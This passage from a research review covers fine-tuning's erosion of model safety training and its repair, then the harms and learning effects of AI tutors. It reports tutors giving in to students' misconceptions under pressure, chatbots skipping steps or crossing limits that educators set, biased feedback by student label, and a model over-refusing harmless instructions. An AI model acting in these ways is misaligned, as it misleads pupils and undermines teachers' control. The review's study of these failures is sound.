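The Canadian group has since become more doubtful about how researchers measure the problem, including in work like its own. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models from the Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family on five sets of harmless examples. They then asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks and checked whether the models could still do their tasks and write sensible text.

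Some adapted models could not write sensible text. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters tended to respond to safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, labelled many of those letters unsafe, and the model's apparent rate of harmful responses rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The single-letter responses showed that the model was broken, but they didn't help anyone do harm.

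The choice of test also changed the conclusions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on maths problems scored as safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. A judge that checked for refusals often gave different results from one that checked for harmful content, because a model can respond safely without refusing. For the smallest Llama model, the two judges often showed opposite trends.

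Harmful responses generally became more common during the first two passes through the training examples, then declined. By the end, only the smallest model was less safe on average than before training. Seth and colleagues trained their models for one pass and measured safety by counting refusals, so they may have tested them near their least safe point and marked some safe replies as failures. This recovery isn't reliable, though, since Fraser and colleagues saw none over five passes.

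A scoring error can make a small loss of safety training look like a collapse. In the first version of his study, Paramkusham reported that a small Llama model failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after legal training. His program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but it missed those with curly apostrophes because it searched only for straight ones. The corrected figure was 10.2%, compared with 8.5% before the training. Across health, law and finance, his two safety-trained models became less likely to refuse in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of only 3.3 percentage points.

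Harmless fine-tuning can seriously weaken safety in a model that otherwise works, though this evidence does not support the claim that fine-tuning always does so. Seth and colleagues trained a Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on one standard test fell from 87.0% to 57.5% while its score on medical exam questions held steady. Single-letter replies cannot explain that drop. They also cannot explain UltraMedical's result, whatever that model's history, because the MedHarm judge rated 47.5% of its responses as containing concrete, usable guidance. Human reviewers agreed with the judge's safety verdicts on 91% of a sample.

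### Repairing a fine-tuned model

The simplest precaution is to mix safety examples into the new training data. Hsiung and colleagues made them 3% of the mix. In the model with the most safety training, this cut harmful output after Alpaca training from 32.3% to 21.7%, while a score for general usefulness fell from 5.96 to 5.66 out of 10. When the new task was summarising conversations, harmful output fell from 29.7% to 2.7% with no loss in summary quality.

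The examples mixed in during fine-tuning have to show refusals. When Paramkusham mixed in the same mostly helpful replies that had weakened Gemma's safety training, his two safety-trained models refused 9.6 points less often on average than after ordinary fine-tuning. He also used more legal and financial examples in these runs, which could explain some of the drop. But that doesn't explain the largest drop, 44.7 points for Gemma on health, where the number of domain examples stayed the same.

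Developers can also correct a model after fine-tuning. SafeLoRA compares the original model before and after its safety training, then adjusts the changes made by fine-tuning to fit that difference. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried it on a Llama model that, after ordinary fine-tuning, solved 68.5% of maths problems and gave harmful responses 6.9% of the time. The safest corrected version gave harmful responses 2.5% of the time but solved only 49.7% of the problems, close to the model's 45.9% before any maths training. Other settings kept nearly all of the accuracy, at 67.8%, and reduced harmful responses to 3.2%. On science questions, the same method made a Qwen model less accurate and more harmful.

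Chhabra and colleagues' method, SPECTRA, strengthens the original model's refusal signal inside the fine-tuned model without further training, mainly for inputs that resemble harmful requests. They tested it on medical, legal and financial models, using harmful requests from each model's field. The attack success rate fell from 28.8% to 11.6% for a medical Llama 2 model and from 71.8% to 7.0% for a financial Gemma model, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% for a financial Llama 2 model.

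SPECTRA raised over-refusal by at most 1.3 points. Chhabra and colleagues measured this with everyday instructions, but a health assistant is more likely to wrongly refuse legitimate questions that sound alarming. The effects on longer conversations were inconsistent. On a test of whether a model keeps following earlier instructions, the financial Gemma model fell from 29.4% to 13.0% and the medical one rose from 10.1% to 23.5%. A tutor that has to keep following an instruction like "one hint at a time" for half an hour would need testing for this.

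SafeTune lets a developer compare several ways to repair the same model's safety training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 80.3% of harmful test requests originally and 51.9% after fine-tuning for legal work. Patching the finished model took seconds and raised the rate to 72.8%. Repeating the fine-tuning with a safety constraint raised it to 93.6%, but this can take hours and requires the original training examples. The rise above 80.3% may partly be over-refusal. Some repairs also damage useful abilities, and one method reduced a model's score on maths problems to zero.

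Repairing a model's general safety training can leave the harm that matters most in a particular field. Seth and colleagues trained a credit assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to test fair lending, the share of responses that brought in characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. After two stages of repair, the general refusal rate reached 97.5%, higher than the original, but the biased justifications still appeared in 83.3% of responses.

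Most of these repairs require access to the model's parameters, which a company doesn't get when it fine-tunes through an upstream developer's service. The upstream developer may add protections itself. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it complied with fewer unsafe requests than before. They suspect that OpenAI had done this, but they could not see what it had added.

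### What this means for products that only use a system prompt

A system prompt can't overwrite a model's safety training, so a product built with one starts with whatever safety the underlying model has. On MedHarm, four commercial models with no added domain training gave unsafe responses 0.2% (GPT-5.3) to 8.7% (Grok-4.3) of the time. UltraMedical, which was already fine-tuned for medicine, did so 61.2% of the time, and a company that only writes a system prompt for it starts from that rate without having done any fine-tuning itself.

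A prompt can still put a model in a situation where its safety training works less well. Nakao and Takemoto set up all their robot controllers with a system prompt and no extra training. The general Llama models, which had seemed very safe on MedHarm, complied with most harmful commands. One possible reason is that the prompt required structured commands instead of ordinary sentences, and safety training may carry over poorly to such formats. The instructions also differed from MedHarm's queries, so it's unclear how much of the gap the prompt caused. Tutors that produce code for diagrams or fill in fixed templates could have a milder form of the same problem. Retrieved documents may also affect safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which retrieval-augmented generation changed how safe models were.

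Prompting also does little to make an unsafe model safer. Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models that had broken the principles more than 80% of the time. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, the small MedGemma model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

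## What harms can an AI tutor do?

Most of the harm an AI tutor can do happens in ordinary lessons. A tutor that refuses every dangerous request can still leave a pupil worse at fractions. Someone who reads only the tutor's replies will miss much of this harm.

In *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) sorted the possible harms of language models in education by what someone has to observe to detect them. Someone can detect a false statement or an insult from the model's output alone. Detecting cheating requires watching how pupils use the tool. To find out whether pupils learn less or teachers work more, someone has to follow the pupils, the teachers and the school. Sycophancy and answer over-disclosure are not on their list. Both are harms of interaction, like cheating, because nobody can tell whether a tutor gave in to a pupil or revealed too much of an answer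 without knowing what the pupil had written.

| Harm | What someone has to observe | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and flawed explanations | Replies, checked by a person who knows the subject | Error rates measured; lasting confusion anticipated |
| Different treatment of different groups | Many replies to the same work under different labels | Measured in tests; effect on real pupils anticipated |
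| Misuse or exposure of pupils' data | Replies, and what each company stores and shares | Anticipated |
| Sycophancy | The whole exchange | Measured in scripted dialogues; effect on learning anticipated |
| Answer over-disclosure | The whole exchange | Measured in real conversations with adults |
| Less learning | Results on unassisted tests | Measured in experiments |
| More work and less discretion for teachers | Teachers and schools | Reported in interviews |

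### What providers and teachers worry about

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Harvey and colleagues interviewed staff at six educational technology providers, each with at least 10,000 active student users. They also interviewed 23 educators, mostly teachers and support staff. All six providers were working on toxic or biased content, privacy violations and hallucinations in the output. They used automatic toxicity detectors, filters for personal information and human reviewers. Only two described any work on how pupils might misuse the tool. One of those had built a separate check to reject messages in which pupils tried to extract answers.

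The educators worried more about wider effects than about output faults. In the paper's interview coding, 15 of the 23 mentioned damage to learning, and 17 mentioned the time they spent finding out about AI tools. Fewer mentioned pupils' social development or the gap between rich and poor school districts. The interviewers asked everyone about output faults but did not suggest most of these wider harms, so it is notable that so many educators raised them.

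Five of the six providers said, without prompting, that they needed to know whether their tool helped students learn, but they had no agreed way to find out. Most relied on user feedback. One complained that models drift away from proven teaching methods towards "the average of the internet instructional style".

Teachers worried less about faults in the models' output because they thought they could catch them. Many used the models only to prepare material, which they checked before pupils saw it. Teachers can check a worksheet this way, but a pupil who uses a tutor at home reads the replies before any teacher does. One educator described children repeating a misconception at school because "the computer said it".

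These interviews show what people feared in early 2024, but not how often any of it happened. Of the 29 interviewees, 27 were in the United States, and 14 of the 23 educators already had a positive opinion of language models. A more sceptical group might also have worried more about the models' output.

### Three replies to one wrong sum

Suppose a pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, having added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers, and three tutors respond differently.

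The agreeing tutor writes "Well done!", which approves both the pupil's wrong answer and, worse, a rule that gives a wrong answer for every pair of positive fractions. Anyone who checks the reply can find this fault.

The answering tutor correctly writes that 1/2 is 3/6 and 1/3 is 2/6, so the sum is 5/6. A pupil who reads the working closely may learn the method, and a worked example can be a sensible start for someone who has never seen it. But this pupil can also just copy down 5/6. The reply doesn't mention the mistake of adding the bottom numbers, so the pupil may repeat it in the next question. The tutor would get full marks on an accuracy test, but the harm shows only when the pupil later works without help.

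The questioning tutor asks, "Is 2/5 larger than 1/2?" Since 2/5 is 0.4 and 1/2 is 0.5, the pupil has started with a half, added something and ended up with less. The question gives the pupil a reason to doubt the rule but leaves the reasoning to them. However, a pupil who can't compare 2/5 with 1/2 will be stuck, and one who sees the contradiction still doesn't know how to add the fractions. The tutor needs a good next step, perhaps a drawing of a bar cut into sixths.

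According to *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), a strong reply to a pupil's mistake should be accurate, address the main misunderstanding, and guide the pupil in steps without giving away the full solution. It should also not invent errors in work that is already right. A tutor that just gives the answer meets the accuracy criterion but few of the others.

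### Wrong answers and convincing explanations

Giving a model the correct solutions does not stop it from making mistakes. In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock statistics exam and received feedback from GPT-4, which had the lecturers' answers. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, found errors in about 7% of the 2,389 feedback messages, or two to three per student. They counted as an error anything that might mislead a beginner, from small technical slips to explanations that got the concept wrong.

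GPT-4 is now an old model, so that rate is weak evidence about current tutors. *EduWild*, a more recent study by Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), covers 900 conversations from February 2025 to July 2026 with 35 chatbots that college educators had set up for their students, their colleagues or the public. An LLM judge, which the researchers had checked against their own labels, still found incorrect content in 10.1% of the conversations. This figure isn't comparable with the GPT-4 rate, which counts messages rather than whole conversations. Some of the conversations also presumably used older models than the chatbots ran on by the end of the period.

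A pupil has some chance of noticing a wrong number, but a bad explanation is harder to spot. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, describe AI feedback in language learning that looks helpful but is flawed underneath. They list six things that good feedback does:

- It identifies what kind of error the learner made, and where.
- It considers whether the language suits the occasion as well as whether it is correct.
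- It suggests why the learner made the error.
- It picks out the corrections that matter most.
- It helps the learner do better next time without simply supplying the answer.
- It helps the learner to set goals and check their own work.

A tutor can correct a mistake properly and still misjudge why the pupil made it. Someone who writes the wrong past form of a verb may not know the form, may have misunderstood the context or may have overlooked the verb's subject. If the tutor picks the wrong cause, it supplies the right verb but doesn't address what the pupil misunderstood or missed. Similarly, when a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5, a tutor might treat the answer as a slip and tell the pupil to check the adding. The pupil checks, finds that 1 + 1 is 2 and 2 + 3 is 5, and becomes more confident in the wrong method.

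Learners are poorly placed to notice such faults because people who need an explanation usually can't judge it. Knight and colleagues argue that teachers often miss them too, and that the errors can build up over time. They base this on reasoning and give no failure rates. Results from a related benchmark, *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), fit the argument loosely. The best models scored 83% to 86% overall, but all the models did less well at giving feedback than at planning lessons.

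Human tutors also misdiagnose errors, and models may be catching up with them in teaching quality. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title, but it cites earlier studies in which humans were better at finding and correcting students' errors, particularly conceptual ones. An imperfect diagnosis may still be worth having for a pupil who would otherwise have no tutor.

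### Giving in to the pupil

A tutor that agrees with a student's mistake in adding fractions may still be able to add them correctly. Developers train general assistants on people's preferences between replies, and people often prefer agreement. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested whether models would abandon a correction when a student pushed back. They wrote dialogues around 360 misconceptions in six subjects, with a language model's help, and used 252 of them for the main test. In each dialogue, the student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student applies pressure, and the tutor replies again.

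The pressure took three forms, illustrated here with fractions. A pupil can appeal to authority ("My notes say you add the bottoms"), ask to be spared ("Please don't tell me I'm wrong again"), or bring in an idea that is valid somewhere else. For example, a pupil might say, "I got one out of two yesterday and one out of three today, so that's two out of five." That is the right way to combine test scores but not to add 1/2 and 1/3, so a tutor that accepts it has switched to a different question without telling the pupil.

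Across 4,529 dialogues, the models endorsed or blurred the misconception in 14.1% of their final replies. The two models had almost the same overall rate but different weaknesses.

| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| An idea from another context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| An appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| A plea not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

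In mathematics, Claude accepted the change of context in 26.2% of dialogues. GPT-5.2's responses varied little with how sure the student sounded. Newer models have replaced both, and Claude or GPT-5.2 might behave differently with a tutoring company's system prompt.

The 14.1% figure depends heavily on who did the grading. Each model also acted as a judge, and GPT-5.2 didn't flag any of its own replies. The two judges disagreed on 530 dialogues. Kasneci and Kasneci read all of these and labelled 520 as sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and overturned 10. If that small sample is typical, the true rate is nearer 23%. On the other hand, they settled the disputed cases while also arguing that sycophancy is a serious risk. Because they scored only the final reply, the results don't show how often the tutor had corrected the student properly before the pressure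 began.

Kasneci and Kasneci discuss three sensible objections to calling this a safety problem. Agreeing too easily may simply be poor teaching, which existing accuracy tests could catch. A tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher, for instance over notation. And blunt correction can put off a struggling pupil. They answer that gentleness is fine, provided the pupil doesn't come away thinking the misconception is right. "Lots of people do it that way at first; let's test it with a half and a half" is kind, and it also shows that the pupil's rule fails, since the rule adds two halves to get 2/4. No real students took part in the study, so it is unknown whether the failures it measured leave pupils with lasting misconceptions.

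### Giving the answer away

Pupils often want a tutor to give them the answer. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) says that students with a general chatbot tend to ask for answers, and that only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. It also cites experiments in which students who used chatbots this way learned less.

In the conversations Liu and colleagues studied, chatbots gave the answer too early 8.6% of the time. That average covers 35 chatbots, only eight of which were mainly meant to help people learn. Most were built to provide information or help with a task, and for those a direct answer is often right. The average can also hide a high rate in a single product. One chatbot gave early answers in about 54% of its 113 conversations, which would account for roughly 60 of the study's 77 cases. In over half of the early-answer cases, the chatbot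 had also made no attempt to find out what the learner already knew.

Withholding help can also be a fault. Liu and colleagues found too much step-by-step guidance in 5.7% of conversations, often with the chatbot repeating itself without making progress. In their example, a student who only needs to look up a definition gets a series of leading questions. A fourth hint also wastes the time of a pupil who already understands why 2/5 is wrong.

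Correcting a tutor's excessive guidance may make it more likely to give answers too early. Liu and colleagues added instructions to ten of the chatbots and tested them with 200 paid college students, half of whom used the original versions. Excessive guidance fell from 17.5% to 0.8% of conversations, while early answers rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With 100 students in each group, the rise could be chance, but it would be expected if a chatbot were told to ask less. All the students were adults, and some were paid to play a role. Twelve-year-olds with homework to finish may press harder for the answer.

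### Treating pupils differently

Researchers usually test for bias by giving a model the same work several times and changing only the description of the student. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) did this in *Marked Pedagogies* with 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). Four models wrote comments on each essay, sometimes with no information about the student and sometimes with a label such as "Black", "English language learner" or "unmotivated".

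The models' comments changed with the student's label. Students labelled as English learners got more corrections of spelling and grammar and fewer comments on evidence and argument. Students labelled Hispanic did too, compared with those labelled White, although the label gave no information about their English. For students labelled as having a learning disability, the models used simpler words and suggested shorter sentences. Students labelled Black received more praise and more invitations to write about personal experience, while those labelled White received more criticism of their reasoning. Praise can also do harm, because a student who hears only that an essay is powerful doesn't learn how to improve it.

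Tan and colleagues also measured the size of these shifts. For each label, they found the 20 words that most distinguished its feedback, then counted how often those words appeared. Words typical of feedback to English learners made up 4.9% of the counted words when the model had no label, and 3.8 percentage points more when it had the English-learner label. Some of this rise was bound to appear because the researchers picked the words from the same feedback in which they counted them, so the comments themselves are better evidence. Some of the adaptation may also be appropriate, since many English learners want help with their English. The missing advice about their arguments is a clearer loss.

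In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) looked at difficulty rather than tone. They told nine models to teach, for example, a "low-income" or "physically disabled" student, and had them either choose among explanations at several levels or write a new one. The study covered 27 characteristics and more than 17,000 explanations. The differences were largest for income and disability and smallest for sex and race. Some didn't follow familiar stereotypes. When choosing news articles, GPT-4o picked easier ones for female students than for male students, but harder ones for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones. When it wrote the explanations itself, both patterns reversed. Explanations that are too hard can serve a pupil as badly as ones that are too easy. The scores are relative to the spread within each group, so they don't show how many grade levels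 apart the explanations were.

Newer models may differ more from one another. Du and Borchers (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models on essay feedback, and only the GPT and Llama models reacted to explicit cues about gender. These models gave more controlling feedback to students labelled as girls and left more choice to those labelled as boys. Tan and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with softer words such as "consider" and "may" in feedback to girls. There is decent evidence that gender labels change the feedback from some models, but much less agreement about how.

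A real tutor may never receive such labels. When Tan and colleagues replaced them with names associated with a race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The risk is therefore greatest where a teacher types in the label or the product reads it from a school record. But removing labels may not be enough, because Weissburg and colleagues cite research showing that models can infer a student's background from the student's writing.

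Dialect is one such clue. Blodgett and Madaio predicted that tutors might push pupils away from African American English, and there is now some evidence that general models do this. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested favoured standard English when continuing a text written in the dialect. Part of the cause may be post-training, in which developers often use a "reward model" to score replies as a person would. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less well, on average, for texts in African American English. Neither study tested a tutor, so the harm to pupils remains a prediction, although a more plausible one than in 2021.

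AI tools for teachers can also treat pupils unequally. Common Sense Media asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini for plans to manage an aggressive student who struggled with reading. It made the same request 50 times with names typical of white students and 50 times with names typical of Black students. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the plans for students with typically Black names were more punitive. The plan for "Annie" included calm responses and consistent praise, while the plan for "Kareem" didn't mention praise. Both companies said they could not reproduce the result, though Google switched off the shortcut for such plans while it did more testing. A teacher might not notice the bias, because each plan could look reasonable by itself and a teacher who asks for only one has nothing to compare it with.

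### What a tutor collects

An AI tutor that adapts to a pupil needs a record of the pupil's mistakes, and more than one company usually handles the pupil's messages. Harvey and colleagues class privacy violations as output faults. That covers a model repeating personal details in a reply, but many other privacy risks, such as a company keeping a child's messages for years, would never show up in a reply.

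Three of the six providers interviewed filtered out possible personal information. Two limited their own access to student data because they didn't want to seem "creepy". Another deliberately collected such data to check whether its tool helped some groups less than others. Both choices are defensible, but they conflict, because a company that doesn't know which pupils are English learners can't easily find out whether it is failing them.

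Two providers let teachers read their students' chats. This helps teachers spot bad advice, but it also lets them see any embarrassing questions a child asks the tutor. The educators' most pressing privacy worry was that a child might tell a chatbot about abuse and no adult would find out. One educator made every outside vendor sign a data agreement and thought legislators should handle the rest.

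Removing names gives only partial protection. Liu and colleagues replaced personal details in their transcripts but warn that the conversation and the course can still reveal who someone is. Their users were adults who had agreed to the research. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools to set clear rules about which student information staff may share with AI tools, and MagicSchool tells teachers not to enter names. These rules for staff don't stop children from entering names themselves. None of this evidence measures how often tutors have exposed or misused children's data.

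### More work and less say for teachers

Companies sell these tools partly on the promise of saving teachers time. Several educators told Harvey and colleagues that they had spent a lot of their own time testing products, reading about them and attending courses, some of which the vendors had paid for. One took a course that gave the impression AI couldn't make mistakes. Another said that editing ChatGPT's drafts sometimes "ends up being more work than just writing it". Nobody timed the work, so the study can't show whether teachers lost more time than they saved.

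Educators also felt they had lost discretion. Eleven complained that companies had designed the tools, or schools had bought them, without asking teachers. Some could use only products that their district had vetted. Others had no guidance and worried about getting into trouble.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that teachers have limited control over a tutor even when they write its instructions. The chatbots in their study skipped a step the educator had required in 53.8% of conversations and crossed a limit the educator had set in 16.6%. Half of the conversations lasted about three minutes or less, so some users may have left before the chatbot reached the step. Even so, chatbots do not seem to follow instructions such as "ask for an attempt first" reliably.

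AI teacher assistants may cause the most trouble for new teachers, who Common Sense Media warns may lack the experience to judge what the tools produce. It calls the assistants "invisible influencers" because they shape lessons in ways that pupils and parents don't see. It advises against using them at all for behaviour plans or for the individual education plans that American schools write for disabled students.

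Teachers also have to decide whether pupils did their own work. One educator told Harvey and colleagues about a student whose school wanted to remove her from her programme after an AI detector rated her essay 98% machine-written. The student said she had written it in Chinese, put it through Google Translate and Grammarly, and asked a friend to correct it.

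## Do students learn more or less when they have an AI tutor?

Students usually produce better work while an AI tutor is helping them. It is harder to establish whether they know more afterwards, and studies have found gains, losses and no difference. By October 2025 there were over 800 papers relevant to AI in schools, but *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) counted only 20 with strong causal evidence. None of those measured effects on pupils in American schools. Several large trials have since begun to fill that gap.

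### Why practice scores mislead

A pupil who gets nine out of ten fractions problems right with the tutor open may have learned to find a common denominator, or may have typed in each question and copied the reply. The score measures the pupil and the tutor together. A test without the tutor can show whether the pupil learned the method.

Students in a course on mathematical proof did better on homework when they had AI support, but not on an exam without it. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 75 randomly chosen students got an AI support system earlier than the other 78. While only they had it, they scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the others, after adjustment for their previous homework. On a midterm exam without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

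Better practice scores do not always mean more learning, even without AI. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a maths practice program called NUMI with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. Some pupils had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Among pupils using a version without AI, this rule raised the share who got three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but it did not improve their results on a test a week later. Some may have just kept trying until they got three in a row.

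Most of these studies report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* cites a review in which most educational interventions achieved 0.1 or less. In an older analysis of 65 studies, human tutoring had an average effect of about 0.33, or 13 percentile points.

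### The Turkish maths experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The school already assigned pupils to classes at random, so the researchers could give different classes different tools. In each 90-minute session, pupils reviewed earlier material by working through practice problems, then took a test without AI. One group had only the textbook and course notes. The other two also had an assistant that ran on GPT-4, which worked like ChatGPT for one group and as a tutor for the other.

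During practice, pupils using the plain version scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those using the tutor version scored 127% higher. On the unassisted test, pupils who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor version did about as well. If pupils without AI had averaged 40 out of 100 in practice and 60 on the test, the plain-version group would have averaged about 59 in practice and 50 on the test, and the tutor-version group about 91 and 60.

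The tutor version ran on the same model as the plain version, but with instructions to give hints rather than the answer. Teachers contributed to these instructions, and the researchers also supplied the correct solution to each problem. The plain version had neither the instructions nor the solutions, and it gave the right answer only half the time, according to the education news site The Hechinger Report. Its arithmetic was wrong in 8% of cases and its method in 42%.

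The plain version of the chatbot could have harmed learning by teaching bad methods or by letting pupils avoid the work. Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation and call the chatbot a "crutch", since many of the pupils' messages just asked for the answer. Their explanation is plausible, but the tutor version both withheld answers and received correct solutions, so comparing the two versions can't show how much each change helped.

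Pupils with the tutor version more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than pupils with a textbook. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that the pupils with the tutor may have lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them the answers.

### The Maryland trial

A larger and more recent trial seems to show that even a tutor built around a course can lower grades. In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites. The 30 taught 2,379 undergraduates in subjects from English to biology. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used retrieval-augmented generation to answer from materials the instructor had selected.

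Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations where they could compare sections of the same course. That drop would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all the courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, or a fall to the 39th percentile, and was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. Recorded participation (discussion posts, assignments and quizzes) fell by 0.90 standard deviations in the same-course comparisons. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as for other students.

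The number of students makes the trial look more precise than it is. The researchers randomised instructors, and students with the same instructor share lectures, exams and a marking style. If one instructor marks harshly, about 80 grades fall together. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect:

**Design effect = 1 + (students per instructor − 1) × intraclass correlation**

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in grades that lies between instructors. With 79 students per instructor and a correlation of 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 78 × 0.10 = 8.8. Dividing 2,379 by 8.8 gives 270, so the trial would be about as informative as one that randomised 270 students individually. The correlations below are illustrative.

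| Intraclass correlation | Equivalent number of separate students | Approximate 95% margin of error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,379 | ±0.08 |
| 0.05 | 485 | ±0.18 |
| 0.10 | 270 | ±0.24 |
| 0.20 | 143 | ±0.33 |

The margin in the bottom row is wider than the 0.29 effect. The real analysis compared similar courses with each other, which can reduce the margin, but the 0.37 estimate comes from only some of the instructors.

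### Can an assistant that few students opened lower everyone's grades?

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, makes the more basic objection that few students used the assistant. Only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. Most use came from one or two science and technology courses. Instructors could switch the assistant to a tutor mode that guides students towards an answer, but only two had it on at the end of term. Bartanen, an education professor, would have expected a tool with so few users to have no effect, and thinks one could reasonably dismiss the findings for that reason alone.

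A rough calculation supports the objection. If the assistant harmed only the 15% who used it, an average fall of 0.37 standard deviations across the class would mean that users lost about 2.5 standard deviations each, enough to take an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. For participation, the same calculation gives 6 standard deviations per user, which isn't believable.

The assistant could have affected students who never opened it. They might have taken its presence on the course website as a sign that AI was acceptable, and used ChatGPT more. Liu, Sweet and colleagues say that readers have to consider the wider AI environment. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a blog post by L O L G O P (2026), reports that grades fell among non-users too and treats this as a sign that the assistant changed how whole classes worked. But non-users' grades would also be lower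 if the 15 instructors with the assistant happened to mark more strictly or set fewer online activities that term.

The Maryland team does not appear to have published a reply to Bartanen. They already concede in their paper that the findings apply to the assistant as the university set it up, not to more guided tutoring. The result is weak evidence that AI tutoring damages learning, partly because a final grade can include homework and so may not measure only what students can do unassisted. It is better evidence that adding an assistant to a course website does little good. *Interact More, Learn More?*, a randomised trial of a similar assistant in a marketing course, found no significant differences in performance.

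### Where students learned more

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports the most striking positive result. In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard had 194 physics students learn one topic from an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of just listening. Half the students started with the tutor, and the two halves swapped the following week. Students' gains on an immediate test were roughly twice as large with the tutor as in the class.

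Kestin's team had built the tutor for that course, and the students were highly motivated. They worked at home, but staff supervised the scheduled sessions over Zoom, the public broadcaster KQED reported. The trial shows that such a tutor can teach a new topic well to students who spend time using it. Kestin has since tried it as a homework assistant and sees promising signs on basic problems but not on advanced ones.

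Less specialised AI has also helped university students. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students learned a new concept and wrote about it. Those without AI went from 30.6% to 56.3% correct on a knowledge test, and access to AI while learning added 7.2 percentage points. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of the immediate gain may not be real, but the researchers still found a benefit a week later. Reyes, apparently describing the same experiment, reports that students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. Those who used it to explain concepts later wrote better essays unaided, while those who used it to generate text lost their early advantage.

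In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook to study for an exam, with rewards for good performance. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the 59th percentile. The researchers were surprised that students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who first had to read on their own.

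Results in schools have been smaller. In the NUMI trial, half the pupils had an AI tutor and half had the same videos, problems and worked solutions without it. The pupils with AI finished fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, among pupils who had to get three questions right in a row, those with AI scored about three percentage points higher on one type of question they had practised. This difference was only marginally significant, and there was essentially no difference on questions they had not practised. The comparison is unusually useful because it isolates the AI's effect, which looks quite small.

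A Python programming course tested a different use of AI. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes a trial in which nearly 800 Taiwanese high-school students used the same AI tutor, which avoided giving answers. Half got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate algorithm chose each problem based on their answers, their edits and the quality of their conversations. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam, according to the think tank AEI, and beginners gained most. Some reports equate this with six to nine months of schooling, though the course lasted only five months and the tutor's inventor, Angel Chung, calls the conversion "not a perfect estimate". Since everyone had the AI tutor, the trial shows that choosing suitable problems helps, but not whether students learn more with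 an AI tutor than without one.

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied a maths website called Goblins. Liu wanted both results released together to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the use of Goblins by 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end maths test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Pupils were not randomly assigned to use it more or less, so the frequent users may just have been keener on maths.

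### Most pupils barely use the tutor

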